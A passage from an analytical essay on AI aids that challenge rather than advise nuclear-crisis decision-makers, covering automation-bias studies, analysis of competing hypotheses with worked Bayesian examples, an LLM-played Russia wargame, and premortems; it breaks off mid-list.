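# Nuclear Crisis Aids That Challenge Leaders Instead of Recommending Actions

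## What a challenging aid is and the decisions it would serve

In a nuclear crisis, a few political leaders and military officers must work out what an adversary is doing, usually from incomplete reports, and choose a response. Computers already help them by combining sensor data and displaying the available options. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have led to proposals for software that would also predict the adversary's reaction to each option, rank the options or recommend one. A smaller group of proposals would instead have software test a leader's reasoning before the leader acts on it.

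A *challenging aid* is a tool that questions the user's reasoning without advising an action, unlike a *recommendation engine*, which ranks options or advises one.

An invented case shows the difference. Two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war, and satellite images show that one side's truck-mounted nuclear missiles have left their bases. The other side's leader leans towards raising the alert level of that country's own nuclear forces. The adversary may be preparing to launch, in which case a higher alert level is prudent. But it may instead be hiding the missiles because it fears losing them to an air strike, which is much of the reason for putting missiles on trucks. A higher alert level could then look to the adversary like preparation for the strike it fears.

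| | Recommendation engine | Challenging aid |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Reports on the adversary, a list of options, and some measure of which outcomes are better | The same reports, plus the option the leader prefers and the reasons for it |
| Output | A preferred option or a ranking, often with probabilities | Explanations, objections and questions, with no ranking of actions |
| Judgement | The program weighs the options and the leader accepts or rejects the result | The leader weighs the options, with more material to weigh |

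The two tools differ in where the options are weighed. A human gives the order in both columns, so the familiar demand for a "human in the loop" does not distinguish them. The difference can be unclear in practice, since a program that prints five objections to raising the alert level and none to leaving it alone has in effect advised against raising it.

Challenging aids have four functions. In the missile case they would look roughly like this:

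- Offering rival explanations of the adversary's behaviour: preparing a launch, hiding the missiles, sending a warning, or running a drill planned before the war.
- Running a premortem, an exercise in which a group assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. Here the group would assume that the leader raised the alert level and that the crisis then got much worse.
- Arguing against the favoured option, by making the best available case for leaving the alert level where it is.
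- Pointing out missing information, such as whether the warheads left the bases along with the launchers, and whether knowing would change the decision.

Researchers have already given language models some of these jobs outside the military. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers on language models in human decision-making and sorts the models' roles into 17 types, four of which come close to a challenging aid. In the "counterargument" role, the user usually has to record a decision before the model proposes the next best alternative. In the "alternative perspectives" role the model generates other views, and in the "minority opinion" role it supports a view that few members of a group hold. As an "implicit reasoner" it sets out the relevant considerations without giving an answer. By a count of the paper's table, these four roles appear in about two dozen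 of the 113 papers, while models that predict an outcome and explain the prediction appear in 19. None of the 17 roles closely matches a premortem or a search for missing facts. Medicine was the most common field, with 29 papers, so much of this experience comes from settings where someone eventually learns the right answer.

### Who decides, and how quickly

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe more collective arrangements in South Asia. India's Nuclear Command Authority has a Political Council under the prime minister and an Executive Council that supports it. Pakistan's prime minister leads a National Command Authority, and the Strategic Plans Division runs nuclear matters. A challenging aid would ultimately serve one person in Washington but a committee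 in New Delhi or Islamabad.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures and systems that warn leaders of attack and direct nuclear forces. The American version comprises, by some estimates, more than 200 systems. It has five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing them. Saltini and colleagues place decision support between warning and targeting. Radars, satellites and aircraft feed the warning systems, which raise an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Decision-support systems then combine the warning with other intelligence and display the result to commanders. Command centres at US Strategic Command and at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, already have software that presents decision options and their consequences, and there are simulation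 tools for "what-if" questions. Software that presents options is closer to a recommendation engine than to a challenging aid, even when it doesn't choose among them.

News of missiles leaving their bases would probably reach the leader by another route, through intelligence staff and ordinary military channels. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) argues that these neighbouring systems deserve as much attention as NC3 itself, because AI inside them can shape a leader's understanding of events without the leader knowing it. A challenging aid would also most likely be placed with the staffs in these systems, since they do most of the interpreting.

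How much room there is for any of this depends on time. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some scenarios and mere minutes in others, above all if a state plans to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming warheads land. Three time scales cover the range:

- Over days, a staff can build explanations, send for more intelligence and argue.
- Over hours, it can do a shortened version of the same work. The missile case starts here, because launchers that have left their bases will soon be hard to find.
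- In the minutes after a warning of attack, a president may have only two or three in which to choose, and a fresh list of rival explanations is more likely to use up the time than to improve the choice.

Challenging aids therefore have their best claim on decisions that come before the warning, such as whether to raise an alert level.

### The argument against advising

The main objection to recommendation engines is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People show this bias when they act on a wrong instruction and when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Shanahan also warns that a tidy assessment can make a leader more confident than the evidence allows, and that the short time, ambiguous reports and extreme stress of a crisis make checking less likely.

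Nuclear crises also give software little to learn from. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that a system trained on other crises is more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, went further in January 2025, telling Breaking Defense that AI handles novelty so badly that one should expect it to "fail catastrophically" in a nuclear crisis. Models have since become much better at unfamiliar problems, so his general claim now looks too strong. But the shortage of cases remains, and there is no record of nuclear wars against which to check even a very capable program's forecasts.

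The experiment closest to the problem, run for an undergraduate thesis, was modeled on a 1983 incident in which the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a satellite system report incoming American missiles and correctly judged the alarm false. Each of the 113 participants read five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 warning indicators in each. Within one minute and 45 seconds, they had to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done in the scenario. One group worked alone. The other two also saw risk assessments that the researcher had written and presented as an AI's. For one of these groups the assessments were reliable in all four rounds, and for the other they included a glaring error in one round.

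In the fifth crisis the indicators looked mild, but the supposed AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among people who had seen only a reliable AI, 31.4% launched the strike. Among those who had seen the AI make a single error, 9.1% did, about the same as the 8.8% among those without AI.

The result is suggestive, but the sample was small. With 113 participants, the percentages fit 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44, so a few different choices would have changed the result. Most participants (68%) reported no significant relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so it is unclear whether people were deferring to a machine or would have deferred to any confident adviser. Participants also received the 67% estimate and the recommendation together, so their effects cannot be separated. This matters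 for the design of a challenging aid because, if the estimate alone led people to launch, withholding the recommendation would not help much.

Peer-reviewed work has used far larger samples and a much simpler task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a preprint of an article that *International Studies Quarterly* published in 2024, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile within seconds, received advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

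In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested whether military training helps. They gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could find the answer by looking carefully, the public followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so less often. The cadets also took into account how well the adviser had been tested. They switched their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both conditions.

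However, the cadets were already better at the task. They got 77% right in practice, against 52% for the public, which is close to chance with only two possible answers. People who can identify the aircraft have less reason to defer to anybody. The statistical controls for individual differences partly address this, but training in AI is only one possible explanation for the cadets' steadiness. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

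None of these experiments tested heads of state or anyone like them, but they do show that ordinary people over-rely on advice they could have checked. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. That fits the Petrov-style result and is a problem for recommendation engines, because people may scrutinize a more accurate engine less when it is wrong.

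The opposite error, rejecting correct machine output, can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overrode it. A challenging aid is more exposed to this failure than a recommendation engine because all of its output is something the user would rather not hear. Users may also trust selectively, accepting a machine's output only when it agrees with them.

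### Rival proposals for AI in a crisis

*The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) contains the fullest proposal for a challenging aid. Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, two retired officers at the US Army Command and General Staff College, want an AI "Chief Skeptic" for national security staffs generally, not specifically for nuclear decisions. The program would make users test each piece of evidence against several hypotheses. As a "calibration governor", it would reject phrases such as "it's likely" and require a numerical probability. It would also simulate scenarios in which the organisation's plan fails. Woolley and McConnell claim that such a tool would have dismantled the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but they have neither built nor tested one, and their evidence is a set of famous failures that look obvious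 in hindsight. The article is a useful specification but very weak evidence that a machine could have changed those decisions.

Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises a paper in which Holmes and Wheeler take a more cautious position. They see AI as a complement to human judgement that can offer an unemotional perspective and help decipher an adversary's multiple motives. In the missile case, that would mean considering fear as a possible reason for the movement. They insist on human oversight, partly because a machine cannot experience the fear or trust that drives the people it is analysing. Their position only partly fits the idea of a challenging aid, because it allows for software that suggests actions.

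Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, argues that AI's value lies in mapping the ways a war could go, and that predicting its actual course is the wrong benchmark. He runs language models hundreds of times through detailed scenarios, including a US–China war over Taiwan in 2030, and studies the spread of outcomes. In these runs, first use of nuclear weapons tends to come when a side faces conventional defeat in the theatre, well before its state is in danger of collapse. Keay reports that human tabletop exercises suggested the same. A leader who assumed that nuclear use comes only at the point of national collapse would learn something from these results. But a spread of outcomes over hundreds of runs looks a lot like a forecast, and a hurried reader may mistake the most frequent path in the runs for the most probable one in a real war.

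Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes the case for scoring options. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) proposes using models of Chinese leaders and their objectives to estimate how China would respond to American strikes. In his invented example, after a conventional attack on a naval base on Hainan island, the model might estimate a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20% of no response, 10% of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2% of one on Hawaii. Commanders could also use it to compare nuclear strike options by their chance of ending the war or provoking a full nuclear response. Humans would still decide, using the model as one input.

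Peters makes a serious argument that planners must guess at the adversary's reaction anyway, so if a model guesses better, refusing to use it is irresponsible. A compact estimate also suits a leader who has no time for a debate. But the argument depends on the model guessing better, which is hard to establish. Weather forecasters can check a 10% forecast by counting how often it rained after they gave one, but nobody can do that for nuclear strikes on Guam. Peters cites wargames at King's College London in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts, and it is hard to see how a user would learn that a model of Beijing didn't share that tendency. Challenging aids draw on the same thin record, and their rival explanations can also be wrong. But presenting an explanation as one of several at least prompts the reader to look for evidence against it, while a figure of 68%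 gives the reader nothing to check.

In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, one contributor argues that the whole worry is misplaced because political leaders would never surrender the most important decision of their lives to a machine. That is probably right about the final order, but the argument is less reassuring about the briefing that precedes it, where Shanahan expects AI to operate unnoticed.

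### What is in use in late 2026

Publicly known uses of AI in nuclear command are mostly for sensing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 30 specialists, describes how the United States already uses rule-based AI to merge early-warning data. The participants could not tell whether the government was considering generative AI. They rated decision support among the riskier uses and knew of no US guidance for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command, control, and communications.

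Specialists disagree about how far nuclear states are moving toward using AI in NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to build AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration was already under way, and expected AI to recommend courses of action "within moments". They inferred this from official statements and from AI companies' work with the US nuclear laboratories, since governments classify much of the detail. Scharre and his co-author Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon was giving nuclear AI lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though AI for NC3 cybersecurity was still moving ahead. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes early-warning systems as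 semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the data, and reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software to connect satellite, radar and other intelligence.

Other states may move faster. Horowitz (2026) expects the most dangerous uses of AI to come from nuclear powers with little confidence in their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. An adversary that moves its missiles out of their bases during a war may lack that confidence.

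None of these accounts describes a challenging aid in service with any nuclear-armed state. Because of secrecy, this is only weak evidence that none exists, but the plans officials discuss in public are for faster warning, better data and quicker options. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, which would allow both aids that recommend actions and aids that challenge leaders.

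## Generating competing explanations of an adversary's actions

No nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted an aid that challenges leaders, but intelligence analysts have had a paper version of one for decades. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), an analyst scores each piece of evidence against several explanations and tries to reject explanations instead of confirming one. ACH is a structured analytic technique, a written step-by-step procedure meant to expose an analyst's assumptions and reduce bias. Richards Heuer of the CIA devised it for analysts working on particularly difficult problems and explained it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of a 1999 book.

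Heuer complained that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and then check whether the reports support it. The reports usually do, because most of them would support other answers too. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) recounts a 1989 experiment that shows this habit. US Army intelligence analysts, working in pairs, estimated which of three routes an enemy attack would take and then received three batches of 15 reports. Each batch contained three reports in favour of each of the two most likely routes and nine neutral ones, so the analysts had no good reason to become more certain. Their confidence tended to rise anyway, whichever route they had started with. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary, but gave them less weight and sometimes attributed them to deception.

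### The eight steps of ACH

In the missile case, with a program doing part of the work, Heuer's steps would run roughly like this:

1. List the possible explanations. Heuer wants a group of people with different backgrounds to name every possibility before they judge any, because people are poor at thinking of them all. A program can add candidates cheaply. Besides a first strike, protection of the launchers, a coercive signal and an exercise, it might suggest that a local commander acted without orders. Heuer thinks that more than seven explanations may be unmanageable.
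2. List the evidence, including the analyst's own assumptions and anything that should have happened but hasn't. If the adversary were preparing a first strike, its submarines would probably be moving too. A program can search the incoming reports for each expected sign and note the signs that nobody has looked for.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark each cell as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant. The analyst works along a row, comparing one item with every explanation before starting the next. A program can draft the marks, with a reason for each, for the analyst to correct.
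4. Refine the matrix. The analyst rewords, adds or merges explanations and removes evidence that fits all of them equally well. Software can flag those rows at once and keep the deleted items in a separate list, as Heuer advises.
5. Work down the columns and try to reject explanations. The one with the fewest inconsistent marks is provisionally the likeliest, and the number of consistent marks counts for little. If the analyst disagrees with the result, Heuer's advice is to look for a factor missing from the matrix and put it in.
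6. Test how far the conclusion depends on a few items. A program is well suited to this, since it can recalculate the result with each report removed or reversed. The analyst still has to judge whether the adversary could have planted one of them.
7. Report the likelihood of every explanation, including the unlikely ones. Heuer notes that "probably" can mean anything from 55% to 85%.
8. Name in advance the future events that would change the conclusion. A program can then watch for them, such as launchers returning to base on the day that an exercise was due to end.

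The third step identifies diagnostic evidence, which is much more likely under one explanation than under another. Heuer compares undiagnostic evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to help a doctor identify the illness.

He also separates unproved explanations from those the evidence contradicts, and would discard only the latter. His example is India's nuclear test of 1998. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon, but a government hiding its preparations would have left few indications to find. An analyst using ACH would have listed "India is preparing a test and concealing it" and asked whether American satellites could detect the preparations anyway. A program should therefore keep displaying an explanation that no report supports until evidence contradicts it.

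### The missile case in marks and in numbers

Suppose that a second report arrives, and the adversary's leaders are moving to bunkers. An analyst might fill in the matrix as follows.

| | Preparing a first strike | Protecting forces from a feared attack | Coercive signal | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles leave their bases | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Leaders move to bunkers | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
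| Inconsistent marks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The missile movement that started the alarm fits every explanation, so it is dropped at the fourth step. The bunker report is evidence against two of the explanations, a signal and an exercise. That leaves a first strike and self-protection tied as the leading explanations, and these are the two the leader most needs to tell apart.

In his fourth step, Heuer suggests considering whether to merge two explanations if little or no evidence distinguishes them. Merging "the adversary means to attack" with "the adversary expects to be attacked" would produce something like "the adversary is readying its nuclear forces", which is true under both explanations and hides which one is correct. A program should therefore propose a merger only when both explanations would call for the same response.

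Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, starts with a *prior*, the probability of each explanation before the new reports. It multiplies each explanation's prior by the *likelihood* of each report, the probability of seeing that report if the explanation were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the *posterior*, the revised probability. All the inputs below are invented.

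| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of missiles leaving | Likelihood of leaders moving | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a first strike | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.036 | 0.09 |
| Protecting forces | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.324 | 0.80 |
| Coercive signal | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.10 |
| Exercise | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.407, and the posteriors add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. Protection is now about nine times as probable as a first strike. A first strike tied for first place in the ACH matrix but is now slightly less probable than a coercive signal, which ranked lower in the matrix.

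The gap between the probabilities of a first strike and protection comes almost entirely from the prior. The missile movement is equally likely under both explanations, so it doesn't change their odds. The bunker report is only a third more likely under a first strike (0.8 against 0.6), so it narrows the odds in favour of protection from 12:1 to 9:1. Someone who had started by thinking the two equally probable would now think a first strike slightly more likely.

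Two advisers can agree about every report and still reach very different conclusions. If one raises the prior for a first strike to 0.20 and lowers the prior for protection by the same amount, the posterior rises to 33%. If the other puts the first-strike prior at 0.01, the posterior is 2%. A screen that shows only "first strike: 9%" hides the prior, which has the most influence on that result. The aid needs to show the prior next to the result, along with who supplied it and why, and let the user change it and see how the result changes. Evidence about the adversary's doctrine and what it did with its launchers in earlier crises can inform the prior, but it remains a judgement.

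Heuer's version allows for this more than the marks alone suggest. He lets analysts replace each mark with the probability of the evidence if the explanation were true, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. He also tells them to list their assumptions about the adversary's intentions as evidence, so a belief that a first strike would be suicidal could get its own row. But that row would add only one inconsistent mark, or perhaps a double one, which is much weaker than a prior of 12 to 1.

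Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that the reports are independent of each other under any one explanation, which they may not be. If an exercise rehearses the whole alert procedure, the leaders will probably go to their bunkers once the launchers have left. Raising that likelihood from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the probability of an exercise from 2% to 8%. A program that treats a dozen consequences of a single order as independent evidence will calculate probabilities that are far too extreme.

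### How ACH has done in experiments

Cheikes and three co-authors ran an early controlled test of whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They described it in a 2004 technical report for the research organisation MITRE, and Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) later published the study in a journal under the same title. The 24 participants worked for a large research company, and 12 had been intelligence analysts. They had to explain the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa*. Nobody has conclusively established the cause, and the candidates were gunpowder rammed in too hard, a spark from friction, and sabotage by the gun captain. Everyone read 60 items of evidence in four batches of 15 and divided 100 points of confidence among the three causes after each batch. Half of the participants filled in an ACH matrix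 as they read.

The researchers had chosen the items so that the early ones favoured over-ramming and sabotage, while the full set favoured friction. Both groups still gave over-ramming the most points at the end, averaging 36 in the ACH group and 43 in the other. The groups differed so little in how far they moved towards friction that the difference could be due to chance.

Cheikes and colleagues also measured how strongly participants' confidence in a cause predicted their ratings of the next batch of evidence for it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, again too small a difference to be conclusive. Among people with no analytic experience, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among experienced analysts, it was slightly higher with ACH. The technique was designed for analysts but seemed to help only people who were not analysts, and even that result is tentative because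 it compares seven people with five.

Participants mistook the direction of a report in only 14 of 984 ratings of evidence that pointed clearly one way. The bias was in how strongly they thought a report counted, so software that only lets leaders mark a report as for or against an explanation would miss it. Having leaders rate the report's strength, and comparing that rating with one from a colleague who doesn't know which explanation the leader prefers, would be more likely to reveal the bias.

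*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a larger experiment in the United Kingdom with 50 working analysts, who had been in the job for an average of 14 months and took part during their normal training. Half were randomly assigned to take a half-day ACH course first and use the technique on the task. The other half took the course afterwards and could work as they liked.

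The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%). They also knew 12 facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke, and what percentage of each tribe shared each trait. By Bayes' rule, he most likely belonged to the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%. With analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), 9 of 25 analysts chose the Conda. Without ACH, 8 of 24 did, and one gave no answer. Random guessing would have produced about six correct answers in either group.

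The analysts' written notes help to explain why ACH did so little:

- Only 3 of the 25 ACH users took the tribes' population shares into account, against 13 of 25 in the other group. The shares are the priors in this problem, and ACH has no step that asks for them.
- Only 5 ACH users counted inconsistent evidence alone, as their training required. Another 19 added up evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better method because it throws less information away.
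- One ACH user out of 25 applied the scoring rule consistently from one item to the next. In the other group, 4 of the 9 analysts whose consistency the researchers could check did so.
- Nine ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix.

ACH did improve some habits. Twenty of its users considered how diagnostic the evidence was, compared with 8 in the other group, and 15 tested how sensitive their conclusion was, compared with 1.

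The analysts also gave a percentage for each tribe and rated the usefulness of each fact. The ACH group's ratings matched the facts' real usefulness much more closely, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.17, but their percentages were no more accurate. On average the ACH group missed the correct values by 26 percentage points and the other group by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Random numbers would have missed by 33. The four percentages should have added up to 100, but their sum averaged 177 in the ACH group and 154 in the other. But when the same analysts estimated only whether the man's tribe was friendly or hostile, their two percentages added up to nearly 100.

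People who judge several possibilities separately tend to overestimate the probability of each, so a program that splits the adversary's motives into four vivid explanations may lead a leader in a crisis to overestimate the most frightening one. Simple arithmetic removes part of the problem. Adjusting each analyst's percentages to add up to 100 cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Much of the gain from averaging came from random errors cancelling out, but the averaged answers also ranked the tribes more accurately. A program can do both calculations quickly.

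The tribe problem is tidier than any real one, and Dhami and colleagues argue that this should have favoured ACH. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the analysts were given all the explanations and a truth serum in the story ruled out deception. The experiment therefore tested ACH's scoring, which did badly, but could not show whether ACH helps people suspect deception or think of an explanation they would have missed.

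Later studies of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have also been discouraging. Martha Whitesmith tested it on a different intelligence scenario and found that it did not reduce the share of participants who showed confirmation bias. In 2020 Christopher Karvetski, David Mandel and Daniel Irwin compared ACH with a worksheet based on Bayes' rule. Neither made people's probabilities more accurate, but statistical adjustment and averaging again helped a great deal. Giving staff the formula is therefore probably not enough, and the software should do the calculations using judgements that people supply.

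Working in a group does not obviously help either. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier study in which nine three-person groups of students used a shared version of ACH. All the groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members had started with similar beliefs. A leader's inner circle in wartime is likely to start with similar beliefs too.

### The quarrel over structured techniques

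US intelligence agencies adopted ACH and related techniques with very little testing. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* notes that a 2004 US law requires analysts to use them. More than a decade later, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that the techniques had still received little systematic evaluation.

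In the best-known general criticism, published in 2018, Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued that such techniques counter one bias without checking whether the analyst has the opposite one. A procedure that reduces overconfidence will make an already cautious analyst too cautious, and a 2014 study had found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were generally underconfident. They also warned that breaking one judgement into dozens of small ones adds inconsistency, because people make each small judgement slightly differently. The notes from the British experiment fit that warning well.

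Heuer reports that analysts who use ACH become less sure of what they thought they knew and give more weight to the alternatives, which he considers an improvement. In the missile case, whether this helps depends on the leader's initial estimate. A leader who is certain of an imminent attack would benefit from doubt, but one who correctly estimates the chance of a first strike at 9% might raise that estimate to 25% after an hour spent on the alternatives, and raise the alert level as a result.

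Defenders of the techniques also cite benefits other than accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that their central value is reasoning that other people can follow, check and defend. A structured assessment leaves a record that reviewers can return to once events have shown who was right, which helps analysts improve. Heuer adds that the matrix shows two people where they disagree. This is a good argument for using one in a crisis staff, where a dispute about "intentions" may turn out to be about one intercepted message. But the record is useful only if it reflects how the analyst reached the conclusion, and for nine of the 25 British analysts who used ACH it evidently did not. Gustafson also claims that the discipline lowers the risk of catastrophic misjudgement even if the gains in accuracy are modest. The experiments offer no support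 for this claim, which is about accuracy in the cases that matter most.

Some of the disagreement arises because people are discussing different versions of ACH. The British Ministry of Defence's handbook tells analysts to score how likely each item would be under each explanation, on a scale from 0 to 4, and to add up the scores. Dhami and colleagues call this a significant departure from ACH. It is also a step towards Bayes' rule, although the handbook adds scores instead of multiplying likelihoods and still leaves out the prior. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes combining structured techniques with forecasting methods, which would at least produce predictions that somebody could later mark right or wrong.

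A small change to a question's wording may help as much as a new procedure. Dhami and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave more accurate and more coherent probabilities when the question mentioned both possibilities. An aid could include the question "How likely is it that they are preparing to strike, rather than doing something else?" and omit the matrix when there is no time for one.

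### Programs that supply the explanations

Paul Davis and John Arquilla of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in reports published in 1991 against relying on a single best estimate of how an opponent thinks. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, they built alternative models of Saddam Hussein, with different assumptions about his motives and willingness to take risks, and looked for strategies that would work under more than one model.

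A model of an opponent can explain what that opponent has done, and it also implies what the opponent will do next. In the missile case, one model might be a leader who expects an air strike and wants the launchers to survive it, and another might be a leader who thinks the war is lost and that striking first is the least bad choice left. Both would order the launchers out, but they would interpret a higher alert level on the other side differently, and they would probably use their submarines and diplomats differently over the following day. A staff should look for diagnostic evidence in those differences. The staff would still need another basis for estimating how likely each explanation was before seeing that evidence.

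DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later tried to automate the reading of evidence. Its programme Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA) aimed to build software that would combine text, images, video and speech from conflicting sources into several explicit interpretations of the same events. The software was supposed to preserve the contradictions that most systems for combining information try to resolve. If state television called the missile movement a drill, one interpretation could accept the broadcast and another could treat it as cover. This would help with the first three steps of ACH, where there is too much material for a human staff to process. But software can produce any number of internally consistent accounts, and a leader needs only the few that would lead to different decisions.

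A staff officer can now ask a language model for six explanations of a missile movement, the evidence that each predicts and a filled-in matrix, and have a first draft within a minute. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, claims that AI tools can now test alternative hypotheses "at scale", but it cites no experiment. More usefully, it proposes that analysts record the data, the prompts and their reasons for choosing a particular model, so that someone else can trace how they reached the result.

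The experiments on ACH suggest that a model would help with generating possibilities and applying a scoring rule the same way 60 times in a row, both of which are hard for people and easy for a model. Dhami and colleagues mention an extended version of the software, Arg-ACH, which also prompts users for their premises and presents them with critical questions. In a test with 20 students, those who used it searched more completely and stated their assumptions more explicitly than those who used ordinary ACH software, though it is unclear whether their conclusions were any better. A model would not help with estimating likelihoods, because there are so few past crises to count that its 0.6 in a cell is as much a guess as an analyst's. Someone on the staff should be responsible for the likelihoods and the prior and able to defend them, and the program should mark its own figures as drafts until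 that person has accepted or changed them.

The most detailed recent trial of an AI model reasoning as an adversary was a wargame at George Mason University in November 2025, described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026). Fifteen military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored inside Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The organisers assigned weights to Russian institutions and priorities for the model to use, and added an escalation penalty that combined the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The model had to produce one national decision each turn.

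The participants and four outside specialists on Russia found much of the play believable. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested at the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and launched deniable undersea operations. This split the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument. The model also invented a legal basis for the Russian presence, which the players then had to work out how to rebut.

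The specialists thought the simulated Russia did not behave like the Kremlin. It was measured and methodical and never made a nuclear threat. One specialist compared real Russian escalation to a repeated game of chicken, which the model did not play. Wolfe attributes this restraint partly to the escalation penalty, which rewarded caution, and partly to instructions that described Russian institutions but not Vladimir Putin's temperament or his fear of humiliation. Models escalated far more readily in the King's College London wargames, so the restraint probably reflects the set-up more than a stable property of the models.

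The model had two other faults that matter for explaining an adversary's actions. Its reasons described what a move achieved but seldom why it had preferred that move to another, and the players complained that they could not read Russian intent. It also got facts wrong. It cited a maritime safety convention for a kind of exclusion zone that the convention does not provide for, and it offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time of the game, and newer models would probably make fewer such errors.

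Even with a better model, there would be no benchmark for judging its behaviour. The specialists judged whether the behaviour looked Russian, and no human team played the same part for comparison. Wolfe concedes that the accuracy of such behaviour is inherently difficult to check. This difficulty matters less if the tool only has to show the leader a neglected possibility.

Wolfe recommends having the model list the alternatives it considered in each turn and why it rejected them. Wolfe also recommends giving it a profile of the leader's tolerance for risk and sensitivity to humiliation. A staff that wanted rival explanations could write several such profiles for the same leader. In the missile case, the staff could then ask which profiles fit a leader who sent the launchers out of their bases and left the submarines in port.

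## Imagining that the chosen plan has failed

Rival explanations help a leader who is still working out what the adversary is doing. Once the leader leans towards an option, somebody also has to ask how it could go wrong, but staff are reluctant to question a plan their boss likes. Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies decisions under pressure, devised the premortem to get round this reluctance. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) explains that the team assumes the plan has failed and asks what did go wrong, rather than what might go wrong, as in an ordinary critique.

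### How the exercise runs

The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout drawn from Klein's 2003 book, allows about an hour for the meeting, which a crisis staff would have to shorten. The steps are these:

1. Everyone gets to know the plan.
2. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan was a complete and embarrassing disaster. The ball doesn't show why.
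3. Each person takes three minutes to write down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure.
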